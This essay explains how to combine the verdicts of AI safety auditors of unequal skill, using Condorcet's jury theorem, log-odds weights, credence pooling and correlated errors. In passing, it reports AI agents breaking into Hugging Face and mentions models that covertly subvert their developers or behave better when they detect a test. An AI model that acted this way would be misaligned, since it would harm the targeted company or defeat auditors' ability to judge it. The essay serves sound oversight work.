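# Aggregating the judgments of AI safety auditors of unequal skill

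## What a panel of AI safety auditors has to decide

An AI safety audit is a formal examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, to find out whether the system is dangerous. The auditor may be a person, a team or another AI system. Several auditors often examine the same system. They may disagree, and some are right more often than others. Whoever reads their reports, such as a company's board, a regulator or a customer, has to combine their judgments into one answer. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, calculated how the reliability of a majority depends on the number of people voting, and his result is still the usual starting point for this problem.

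*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats an audit as a formalized evaluation process that uses one or more testing procedures. These include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and uplift studies (experiments on how much a model helps people do something harmful). Some tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. Others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying. An audit can also cover the company that develops the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses developers rather than a single model, and draws on private information about how each uses and monitors AI internally.

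### Who audits, and under what rules

Small research organisations do some of the most prominent outside work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what models can do and what risks follow. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies model behaviour and the quality of tests. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named these three and Goodfire, a lab that analyses the internal workings of models, as the first outside teams to work inside the company under its new scheme. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps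 in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Governments also audit AI systems. In a reply published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes among its outside testers. Consulting firms have entered the field more recently. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company.

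AI systems already do part of the auditing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them as saying that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Even a single audit can therefore include several judges of quite different quality.

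Most of this activity rests on pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers: internal company controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer. The accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so the committee may well receive reports that differ in both method and conclusion. NPR reported that week that no law yet required outside evaluations and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them.

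Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, from the law firm Hunton, describes it as the first law in the country to mandate annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. The engrossed bill, a draft from before the governor's signature, is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It calls for the auditor to report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe.

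One reason to have several reports on the same system is that no team can test everything. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that the design of such tests leaves too many choices for any one research team to explore (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company coordinated outside assessments of GPT-5 for long-running autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things, and let outside teams apply their own methods.

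When auditors examine different hazards, the panel should not put their reports to a vote, because one confirmed hazard is enough to conclude that a model is unsafe. If one team shows that a model helps people make a biological weapon, the model is not safe just because three other teams found no problems with its hacking, honesty or monitoring. The difficult case is when several auditors give different answers to the same question. METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI and Apollo's search for covert subversion look similar enough for this to happen.

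### Questions that have a true answer

A method for combining verdicts can improve the panel's chance of being right only if the question has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls a decision "correctness-apt" if some fact independent of the vote makes it correct or incorrect.

"Safe" may not pass this test. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the Illinois bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, likewise found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Even Staufer and colleagues, who want more auditing, say that the standards behind evaluations rest on subjective human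 values.

The objection seems right about the word "safe" on its own. How much danger to accept in exchange for a useful product is a question of values, and two auditors who agree on every fact may still disagree about it. Neither would be mistaken, so it makes no sense to ask which of them is more often correct.

Many of the questions that auditors receive are more definite. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI. The most factual is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is true or false once the auditors agree on what counts as an attempt. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which a team can test by planting examples and counting how many the monitors catch. A third is that training did not incentivize subversion. This is a claim about causes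 and much harder to check, but it still has an answer. The fourth, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion, is less definite because it depends on what counts as "strong". The Illinois audit also includes both kinds of question. Auditors can establish as fact whether a developer published its framework, but judging whether it complied "substantially" depends partly on taste.

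A panel can often make a vague question precise by naming an event. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's definition of catastrophic risk describes a single incident, of certain listed kinds, in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. "Would this model, if released, contribute to such an incident within two years?" has a true answer, even though no auditor knows it on the day of the vote, and perhaps nobody ever will if the company doesn't release the model. Jury theorems only require that the answer exists, but measuring how often an auditor is right also requires past answers that somebody can look up.

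### The decision and its two errors

Suppose the panel has settled on a factual question of this kind, so that the system's true state is either unsafe or safe. Before any auditor reports, the decision-maker has a prior probability that the system is unsafe, say 10%. Each auditor then reports either a yes-or-no verdict, such as "unsafe" or "no problem found", or a credence, which is the auditor's probability that the system is unsafe. A credence carries more information, since an auditor who says "unsafe" may be 55% sure or 99% sure.

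The decision-maker can go wrong by releasing an unsafe system or by holding back a safe one, and the two errors rarely cost the same. Write M for the cost of the missed danger, F for the cost of the false alarm, and q for the probability that the system is unsafe once all the reports are in. Releasing the system has an expected cost of q × M, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. Holding back is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

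q > F / (F + M).

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%.

How far a report should move q depends on how good the auditor is. The examples in the table use a hypothetical auditor who has examined 100 systems, of which 10 were unsafe.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Probability that the auditor's verdict is right | The auditor judged 80 of the 100 systems correctly: 80% |
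| Detection rate | Share of unsafe systems that the auditor flags | The auditor flagged 8 of the 10 unsafe systems: 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe systems that the auditor flags | The auditor flagged 18 of the 90 safe systems: 20% |
| Log-odds | Natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up | A credence of 10% is −2.20, one of 50% is 0, one of 90% is +2.20 |
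| Independence given the truth | Once it is fixed whether the system is safe, one auditor's error tells nothing about another's | A second team misses 20% of unsafe systems, whether or not the first team missed them |

Skill can mislead unless it is read alongside the detection rate. An auditor who passes every system without looking would have been right about 90 of these 100 and would seem better than the careful auditor in the table, but would have a detection rate of zero.

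On the log-odds scale, the prior of 10% is −2.20. The auditor in the table flags unsafe systems four times as often as safe ones (80% against 20%), so a flag adds ln 4, or 1.39. This brings the total to −0.81, which is a probability of 31%. A second flag from an equally good and independent auditor raises the probability to 64%. One flag and one "no problem found" cancel out, because with these error rates a clean report subtracts exactly what a flag adds.

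If two of five such auditors flag the system and three find no problem, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 10% to 2.7%. The company should then release the system if its threshold is 10%, as the majority suggests, but hold it back if its threshold is 1%. A simple majority vote leaves out the prior and treats releasing an unsafe system and holding back a safe one as equally bad. A decision-maker who adopts majority voting accepts that assumption, even without having considered it.

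### Condorcet's theorem, and where real panels depart from it

Condorcet considered a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to reach the right answer (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and their probability of being right approaches 100% as group size increases.

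Take five independent auditors who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. A majority of three such auditors would be right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92.2%. When each auditor is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single auditor. For example, if five auditors are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

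Later writers usually assume that members' judgments are independent given the true state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this version, each member must also be right more than half the time in each state, a stricter requirement than Condorcet's. An auditor who passes every system can meet his original condition but fails this one. In both versions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. That is implausible, and the encyclopedia treats it as a reason to doubt the premises.

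Independence among auditors is hard to achieve. Auditors who work separately and never speak can still make the same mistake because they relied on the same misleading evidence. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that detect a test and behave better while it lasts. A model that did this reliably could mislead every team on the panel.

The arithmetic also depends on each verdict being the auditor's honest opinion. An auditor might soften a finding to stay on good terms with the developer. METR has disclosed, as NPR noted, that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep relations cordial. Another auditor might overstate a danger because they expect their colleagues to miss it. Counting verdicts cannot correct for either distortion.

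Hardly any real panel has auditors of equal skill, and readers of audits often cannot tell how unequal the auditors are. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 gave some details of the auditors' expertise and only three described their background. Consider a panel of five in which two auditors are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, all of them independent and honest. With one vote each, the majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong auditor alone. Discarding the three weaker auditors' verdicts would still waste evidence. A weighted majority, in which each verdict counts in proportion to the log-odds that the auditor is right, uses their votes without letting them overrule two strong auditors who agree.

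## How to weight auditors whose skill is known

The log-odds weight comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved the result in 1979, and the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush separately published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), Shapley and Grofman worked out what it means for small groups and acknowledged that the same mathematics had already appeared in work on pattern recognition and automata.

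### Deriving the weight

An auditor who is right with probability p, whether the system is safe or unsafe, flags an unsafe system with probability p and a safe one with probability 1 − p. A flag is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe (the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe) by this ratio, and a clean report divides the odds by it. The ratio is 9 for an auditor who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time.

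If the auditors' errors are independent given the truth, the ratios from several auditors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the reports = log-odds before + weights of the auditors who flag − weights of the auditors who do not,

where each auditor's weight is w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If safe and unsafe were equally probable before the audits and both errors are equally bad, the decision-maker does best to choose the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight. No other way of using these verdicts can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every pattern of verdicts.

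An auditor who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The weight is 0.41 at 60% skill, 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. It rises so steeply near the top that one auditor at 99% outweighs two at 90% who disagree with them. Any base of logarithm will do, since a change of base multiplies all the weights by the same number. (Shapley and Grofman's printed weights, such as 0.954 for 90% skill, are base-10 logarithms, although their text calls them natural ones.)

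An auditor who is right less than 50% of the time gets a negative weight. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) applies the rule to panels of language models that include persistent adversaries. It describes a model with log-odds of about −1.4, which means the model is right about 20% of the time. Its endorsement of an answer counts as evidence for the other answers. A safety panel should be wary of giving people negative weights, because these weights only work while the auditor keeps being wrong, and a hostile auditor who learns of the weight can mislead the panel by telling the truth.

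Each auditor's weight depends only on that auditor's own skill. Shapley and Grofman found this counterintuitive and distinguished weight from power, the ability to change the outcome, which does depend on the other auditors on the panel. For example, an auditor with a weight of 0.41 can be decisive on one panel but have no influence on the outcome of another.

The derivation assumes independence. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich call this the only truly restrictive assumption, because a decision-maker can estimate the prior from data. They also show how to proceed when skill must be estimated from a limited track record. Danziger found that the best possible decision rule matches a familiar voting procedure, such as a weighted majority, only under very stringent conditions.

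Researchers have recently used the same weight to combine the answers of several language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that when all the models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a simple majority vote is optimal. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives a version for questions with more than two possible answers, in which the weight is ln(p × m/(1 − p)) and m is the number of wrong answers. If auditors rate a system on a five-step scale of danger, an auditor who picks the right step 40% of the time has a weight of 0.98, although 40% accuracy on a yes-or-no question would be worse than guessing.

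### The five-auditor panel

The panel from the previous section has two auditors with 90% skill and three with 60%. Each strong auditor has a weight of 2.20 and each weak auditor has a weight of 0.41, so the three weak auditors have a combined weight of 1.22. If the strong auditors agree, the weak auditors can't outvote them. If the strong auditors disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the three weak auditors decides.

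The strong auditors are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and in those cases the majority of the weak auditors is right 64.8% of the time. The weighted majority is therefore right with probability

0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

One strong auditor alone is right 90.0% of the time, and a simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time. Shapley and Grofman give the same three figures for this panel. The simple majority does worse almost entirely because of cases in which both strong auditors are right and all three weak auditors are wrong, which happen 5.2% of the time. The three weak auditors rightly outvote the two strong ones 0.2% of the time.

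The 92.7% figure is an average over all patterns of verdicts, and some patterns deserve much less confidence. With an even prior, the panel's answer is 96% likely to be right when both strong auditors support it and all three weak ones oppose it, but only 60% likely when the strong auditors split and the weak ones divide two to one. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the winning side.

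The decision-maker does not need to know the skills precisely. Shapley and Grofman point out that many sets of weights produce the same decisions, and this panel can simply give each strong auditor two votes and each weak auditor one. This rule stays optimal as long as the two strong auditors are equally skilled, at any level above about 65%. It changes if one strong auditor is clearly better than the other. If one is at 90% and the other is above 93%, the better one should prevail when they disagree, even if two of the three weak auditors side with the other. According to Karotkin, Nitzan and Paroush, in *The essential ranking of decision rules in small panels of experts*, only seven weighted majority rules can be optimal for panels of up to five with symmetric alternatives, and choosing among them is much easier than estimating five skills to two decimal places.

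### When one auditor should decide alone

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, prove that the best auditor should decide alone if and only if that auditor's weight is greater than the combined weight of the others. This assumes that the prior is even and the two possible errors are equally bad.

Shapley and Grofman give an example with three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The weights of the first two add up to 0.61, less than the third person's 0.85, so the third should decide alone. This gives the right answer 70% of the time, against 67.3% for a majority vote. If the first person's skill rises to 65%, the first two have a combined weight of 1.02 and can outvote the third when they agree. Simple majority is then the best rule and is right 71.9% of the time.

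It takes at least six auditors with 60% accuracy, all in agreement, to outweigh one auditor with 90% accuracy. If the five-auditor panel had one such strong auditor and four weak ones, the strong auditor should therefore decide alone. A simple majority of that panel would be right 78.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong auditor.

Adding a second strong auditor makes the weak ones useful, because they can break ties between the two strong ones. Two auditors who are each right 90% of the time, and who toss a coin whenever they disagree, are still right only 90% of the time. If one 60% auditor breaks the ties instead, accuracy rises to 91.8%, and with three it reaches 92.7%.

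### When adding weaker auditors helps

If the decision-maker uses the right weights, an additional auditor never makes the panel less accurate, because at worst the new verdict changes nothing. Adding auditors can reduce accuracy when each auditor gets one vote. For example, a panel with skills of 90%, 90% and 60% is right 91.8% of the time by simple majority, but adding two more auditors at 60% reduces this to 87.7%.

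*Are Two Better than One?*, by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, shows that two newcomers are certain to improve a simple majority if their combined weight exceeds that of the best existing member. The pair can change the result only when the existing panel is split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. This helps if the minority is right and harms if it is wrong, so the pair's effect depends on how often both are right compared with how often both are wrong.

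Their example is a panel whose members all have 70% skill. Adding two auditors with 60% and 65% skill improves such a panel whatever its size, because the newcomers' log-odds, 0.41 and 0.62, add up to more than the 0.85 of an existing member. With three original members, the accuracy of the majority vote rises from 78.4% to 79.6%, although the average skill falls. The condition also implies that a panel with only two levels of skill always gains from adding one auditor of each level. Adding one at 90% and one at 60% to the five-auditor panel raises the accuracy of its simple majority vote from 87.7% to 92.3%.

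### Auditors whose two error rates differ

So far we have assumed that each auditor is equally reliable on safe and unsafe systems. Real auditors often are not, and then a flag and a clean report carry different amounts of information. A flag multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by the auditor's detection rate divided by their false-alarm rate. A clean report multiplies those odds by the share of unsafe systems the auditor misses divided by the share of safe systems the auditor passes.

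Suppose that auditor A detects 80% of unsafe systems and raises false alarms on 5% of safe ones. A flag from A multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and a clean report divides them by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Auditor B has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, so a flag from B only doubles the odds and a clean report divides them by 1.75. If the prior is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the two reports can lead to four results:

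| A's report | B's report | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 78% |
| Flag | No problem found | 50% |
| No problem found | Flag | 4.5% |
| No problem found | No problem found | 1.3% |

In the two middle rows, the probability of danger is eleven times as high when the flag comes from A. Anyone who only counts flags will miss this difference, because both rows have one flag and one clean report.

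A weighted vote can still represent these auditors. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) sets each member's weight to the logarithm of the ratio between the effects of the member's two possible verdicts. A's weight is ln(16 × 4.75) = 4.33 and B's is ln(2 × 1.75) = 1.25, so A's vote counts about three and a half times as much as B's. The total weight that the panel requires before it calls the system unsafe accounts for the remaining difference between a flag and a clean report.

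The simpler formula, ln(p/(1 − p)), can give an auditor too much weight. It would give 2.20 to the auditor from the previous section who passes every system and is right 90% of the time. The correct weight is zero, because the verdict is the same whether the system is safe or not. The formula can also give too little weight. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a member whose verdict is wrong nine times out of sixteen and still deserves some weight. In audit terms, three quarters of the systems are safe, and the auditor flags two thirds of the safe ones and three quarters of the unsafe ones. The auditor's verdict is still useful because unsafe systems are slightly more likely to be flagged than safe ones.

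Under simple majority voting, uneven error rates are a mild disadvantage. *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2016) considers a panel of equally skilled members joined by two newcomers whose average skill matches the panel's. The best pair has one stronger and one weaker member, followed by two equal members, and then two members who are both better in the same state. For a panel of three who are each right 70% of the time, the enlarged panel's majority would be right 83.9% of the time with newcomers at 60% and 80%, 83.7% with two at 70%, and 83.4% with two who are right 80% of the time in one state and 60% in the other. The second and third pairs can switch places when one state is much more probable than the other. Most AI systems that reach an auditor may well be safe, so the ranking is a weak guide for choosing safety auditors.

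### Error costs and the single dissenter

The threshold from the previous section, F/(F + M), becomes one more term in the sum. Nitzan and Paroush's general theorem adds the prior and the costs to the weighted votes. In the terms used here, the decision-maker should hold the system back when

log-odds of the prior + weights of flags − weights of clean reports + ln(M/F) > 0.

If the prior is 10% and a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the first term is −2.20 and the last is +2.20. They cancel, leaving a plain weighted majority. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the two terms add up to +2.40, and the panel starts well on the side of holding back. For the five-auditor panel, with each auditor equally reliable on safe and unsafe systems, the consequences are:

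| Reports | Probability that the system is unsafe | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong auditors flag, the three weak ones do not | 73% | Hold back | Hold back |
| One strong auditor flags, the other four do not | 3.2% | Release | Hold back |
| All three weak auditors flag, the strong ones do not | 0.46% | Release | Release |
| One weak auditor flags, the other four do not | 0.09% | Release | Release |

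At the 1% threshold, one flag from a strong auditor should stop the release even if the other four auditors find nothing. The strong auditor is probably wrong, since the chance of danger is only 3.2%, but that is too high when missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Three flags from the weak auditors should not stop the release, even though three is a majority of the panel.

At this threshold the weak auditors have no influence. The company releases the system only if no strong auditor flags it, so each strong auditor has a veto. Nitzan and Paroush prove that the best rule can ignore the least skilled members in this way. The panel now misses 1% of unsafe systems, compared with 7.3% under the weighted majority, but it also holds back 19% of safe ones instead of 7.3%.

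If the stakes are higher still, the panel's reports cannot change the decision. Another of Nitzan and Paroush's corollaries covers this case, in which the prior and the stakes together outweigh all the members' weights combined. Five clean reports from this panel divide the odds of danger by 273, which lowers a 10% probability of danger to 0.04%. That is still too high if a missed danger is more than about 2,460 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that accepts such a ratio should not release the system, whatever these five auditors report. It needs better auditors or a safer system before an audit can justify a release.

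### Combining credences instead of verdicts

If the auditors report credences, the decision-maker has to choose a way of pooling them. Suppose that three auditors give credences of 80%, 80% and 50% that a system is unsafe, and that the prior was 50%. Three common methods give quite different answers:

| Method | Calculation | Result | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | Average the credences | 70% | One auditor's credence is right, and nobody knows whose |
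| Geometric (logarithmic) pool | Average the log-odds and convert back to a probability | 72% | The auditors have judged the same evidence |
| Bayesian multiplication | Start from the prior and add each auditor's change in log-odds | 94% | Each auditor has separate evidence and all began with the same prior |

The linear average is the easiest method to explain, but it can never leave the range of the reports, so two auditors who independently found good evidence of danger count for no more than one. Its result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after an update on new evidence. If a public test later quadruples the odds of danger, averaging before the update gives 90.3% and averaging after it gives 89.4%. The geometric pool gives 91.0% either way. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling has a procedural justification but not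 an epistemic one, meaning that it can be a fair way to treat the participants without being the right way to use what they know. They defend the other two methods on epistemic grounds and choose between them according to whether the information is shared or private.

If all three auditors read the same test results, the two reports of 80% are two readings of the same evidence, and averaging on the log-odds scale treats them that way. But this averaging matches a full Bayesian calculation only in special cases, such as when the auditors share a prior and each auditor's evidence only rules out some detailed possibilities. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, describe their own conditions for the match as restrictive.

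For example, suppose there are four equally probable possibilities, and the system is safe in two of them and unsafe in the other two. One auditor rules out the first safe possibility and another rules out the second. Each now reports a credence of 67% that the system is unsafe, although their findings together prove that it is. Geometric pooling over all four possibilities gives the correct answer, 100%. Geometric pooling of the two yes-or-no credences gives 67%, and Bayesian multiplication of them gives 80%. No formula can recover information the auditors left out of their reports, which is a good reason to ask for credences about specific failures rather than about "unsafe" alone.

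The log-odds weights come from Bayesian multiplication. With an even prior, a flag from an auditor with 90% skill has the same effect as a reported credence of 90%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, recommend a family of rules of this kind and note that they map neatly onto Condorcet's voting results. Under these rules, the pooled credence can be higher than any single report, which they call synergy. Here it is 94%, although no auditor was more than 80% sure. Easwaran and colleagues argue that synergy is a virtue, and they are right when the evidence is separate. If two teams find different signs of the same danger, somebody who knows of both should be more worried than either team.

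*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes cases where multiplying in this way effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. It also argues that laypeople can sometimes use the method to resolve disagreements between experts. A board member who cannot evaluate the technical work is much like these laypeople.

A credence of 50% is neutral only if the prior was also 50%. If the prior was 10%, an auditor who reports 50% has found evidence that multiplies the odds of danger by nine, and the three reports together bring the probability to 99.9%. Multiplying the reported odds without correcting for the prior is a mistake. Two auditors who learn nothing from their tests will both report the 10% prior, and the pooled answer should stay at 10%. Multiplying their raw odds would give 1.2%, which treats two uninformative audits as evidence of safety.

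This calculation needs no extra weights for skill if the auditors are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the systems they give an 80% credence of being unsafe turn out to be unsafe. A less skilled but calibrated auditor will report credences closer to the prior, so the formula will give them less influence. A panel should forbid credences of exactly 0% or 100%, because a single one overrides all the other reports under both the geometric pool and Bayesian multiplication.

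Auditors of the same AI system usually share some evidence and have some of their own. For the three reports in the table, the right answer would therefore usually lie between 72% and 94%, depending on how much evidence the auditors share.

### When votes have to count equally

A panel may be unable to use weights. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention confidentiality and simplicity as reasons. If the votes are secret, nobody can give more weight to the better voters. They call the best weighted rule "first best" and the best rule that treats all votes alike "second best". The second-best rule is always a quota, a fixed number of votes needed for one of the two decisions. With an odd number of members and complete symmetry between the two states, the second-best rule is simple majority.

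Equal votes can give less skilled members a reason to ignore their own evidence when they vote. One of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples has three members, one who is always right and two who are right two thirds of the time. If all vote honestly, the majority is right eight times out of nine. If one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the expert decides, so the committee is always right. Both have to do this, because if only one does, the committee's accuracy falls to five in six.

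The same trick works in the five-auditor panel. If one weak auditor always flags and another never does, regardless of what they find, their votes cancel and the other three decide by majority. The panel's accuracy then rises from 87.7% to 91.8%.

Abstention can do even better. Another of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's committees has three members with 80% skill and two with 65%, and one answer has a prior of 60%. The first-best rule is right 90.2% of the time and simple majority 89.0%. Simple majority improves to 89.6% if the two weaker members cancel each other out, and to 90.2% if each of them votes only after reaching one of the two conclusions and abstains after the other. Abstaining this way in effect gives each weaker member half a vote, as the first-best rule does.

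The five-auditor panel also needs each weak member to have half a vote, and it can achieve this without formal weights and still reach the full 92.7%. Two of the weak auditors could vote only when they want to flag a problem, and the third only when they have found none, with the panel counting a tie as "safe".

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's main theorem shows that when panel members share a goal and make simple yes-or-no judgments, the same quota is best whether all, some or none of them vote strategically. The result does not extend to members with different degrees of certainty. In a counterexample with two members, a quota of two is better if both vote honestly, but a quota of one is better if the second member votes strategically when unsure.

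In safety audits, strategic voting is a poor way to make up for giving equal votes to auditors of unequal skill. An auditor who signs "unsafe" regardless of the evidence publishes a false report, which teaches a regulator nothing about the system or the auditor's skill. Abstaining is less misleading but still hides half of what the auditor found. The theorem also assumes that all members want the right answer, whereas some auditors depend on the developer for access or income. Weighting votes by skill removes the need for strategic voting, since Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that under a first-best rule, members who share the goal can do no better than to vote honestly.

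### Fairness, accountability and accuracy

The argument for equal votes is stronger in politics than in auditing. Citizens have a claim to an equal say because the decision governs their lives. Auditors are on the panel to find out whether a system is dangerous, and the people who would suffer from a mistake are mostly not on it. Those people have reason to care how often the panel is wrong, and little reason to care whether each auditor had the same influence. In the five-auditor panel, equal votes produce about twelve wrong answers in a hundred, and weighted votes produce about seven.

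Accountability is the better argument for equal votes. If the company under audit sets the weights, it can favour the most lenient auditors. An auditor with a low weight may also feel less responsible for the result or put less work into it. With equal votes, only the panel's membership can be manipulated, and an outsider can check the outcome by counting. Shapley and Grofman add that simple majority may be close to optimal in large groups, but this is little help to a panel of three or five.

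A panel can answer much of this objection by having someone other than the developer fix the weights before the audit begins, and by publishing each auditor's verdict separately. Outsiders can then repeat the calculation and see what different weights would have produced. If weighting is still too contentious, selecting auditors carefully provides most of the same benefit. A panel of the two strong auditors and one weak one, with one vote each, is right 91.8% of the time, less than a percentage point below the best that all five can do.

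## Why agreement between auditors can be worth little

Suppose two auditors have given the same verdict on 82 of the last 100 systems. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, this is the expected amount of agreement, because both would be right about 81 systems and both wrong about one. Two auditors who are each right only 60% of the time can agree just as often if they make the same mistakes, for example by both being right about 51 systems and both wrong about 31. A verdict they agree on is then right only 62.2% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the first pair, and is hardly more reliable than the verdict of one of them alone.

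The verdicts don't show which kind of pair a company has hired. Somebody has to find out later which systems were unsafe and check whether the auditors were wrong about the same ones. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the auditors are always wrong about the same systems. For the second pair, ρ is 0.63. Using the log-odds weights from the previous section means assuming that ρ is 0, which would give the second pair's shared verdict a 69% chance of being right instead of 62%. The gap widens quickly as more auditors join.

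### Why auditors make the same mistakes

Auditors who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors if they see the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and stops them from talking to each other. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most competent economists will give the same wrong answer. In an AI audit, the misleading evidence might be logs that the developer selected, or the good behaviour of a model that has detected the test.

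A shared method can do the same damage even if every team collects its own data. The economists may all assume that certain credit derivatives rarely fail together, and auditors may all use the same language model to read transcripts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model each expert's estimate as a weighted sum of cues plus noise. They find that correlation among the cues is central to correlation among the experts. Two teams that run different tests may therefore make the same mistakes if both tests respond to the same features of the system.

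In this model, Broomell and Budescu also show that experts' judgments become more alike when they all receive more cues, and less alike when the judgments are noisier. A low correlation between auditors therefore doesn't prove that they are good, because two careless auditors may look independent when each makes mistakes at random.

Auditors can also influence each other directly. An auditor who reads a colleague's draft may abandon a correct verdict to match it, and when auditors speak in turn, later speakers have more opportunity to do this. A verdict changed to match a colleague's adds little, even though the auditor who changed it had evidence of their own.

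Finally, auditors may share an incentive to stay on good terms with a developer, as any outside team does if, like METR, it depends on the developer for access. Auditors who fear losing access will tend to miss dangers together but not to raise false alarms together. Their reports that find no danger are therefore worth less, though their warnings remain credible.

Keeping auditors apart only prevents them from influencing each other. The panel needs new tests if the auditors all rely on the same logs, and someone other than the developer to control their pay and access if they all fear that developer.

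### The effective number of auditors

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit tends to be remarkably low. If n auditors make equally large errors on average and every pair of them has the same error correlation ρ, the effective number of auditors is

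n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

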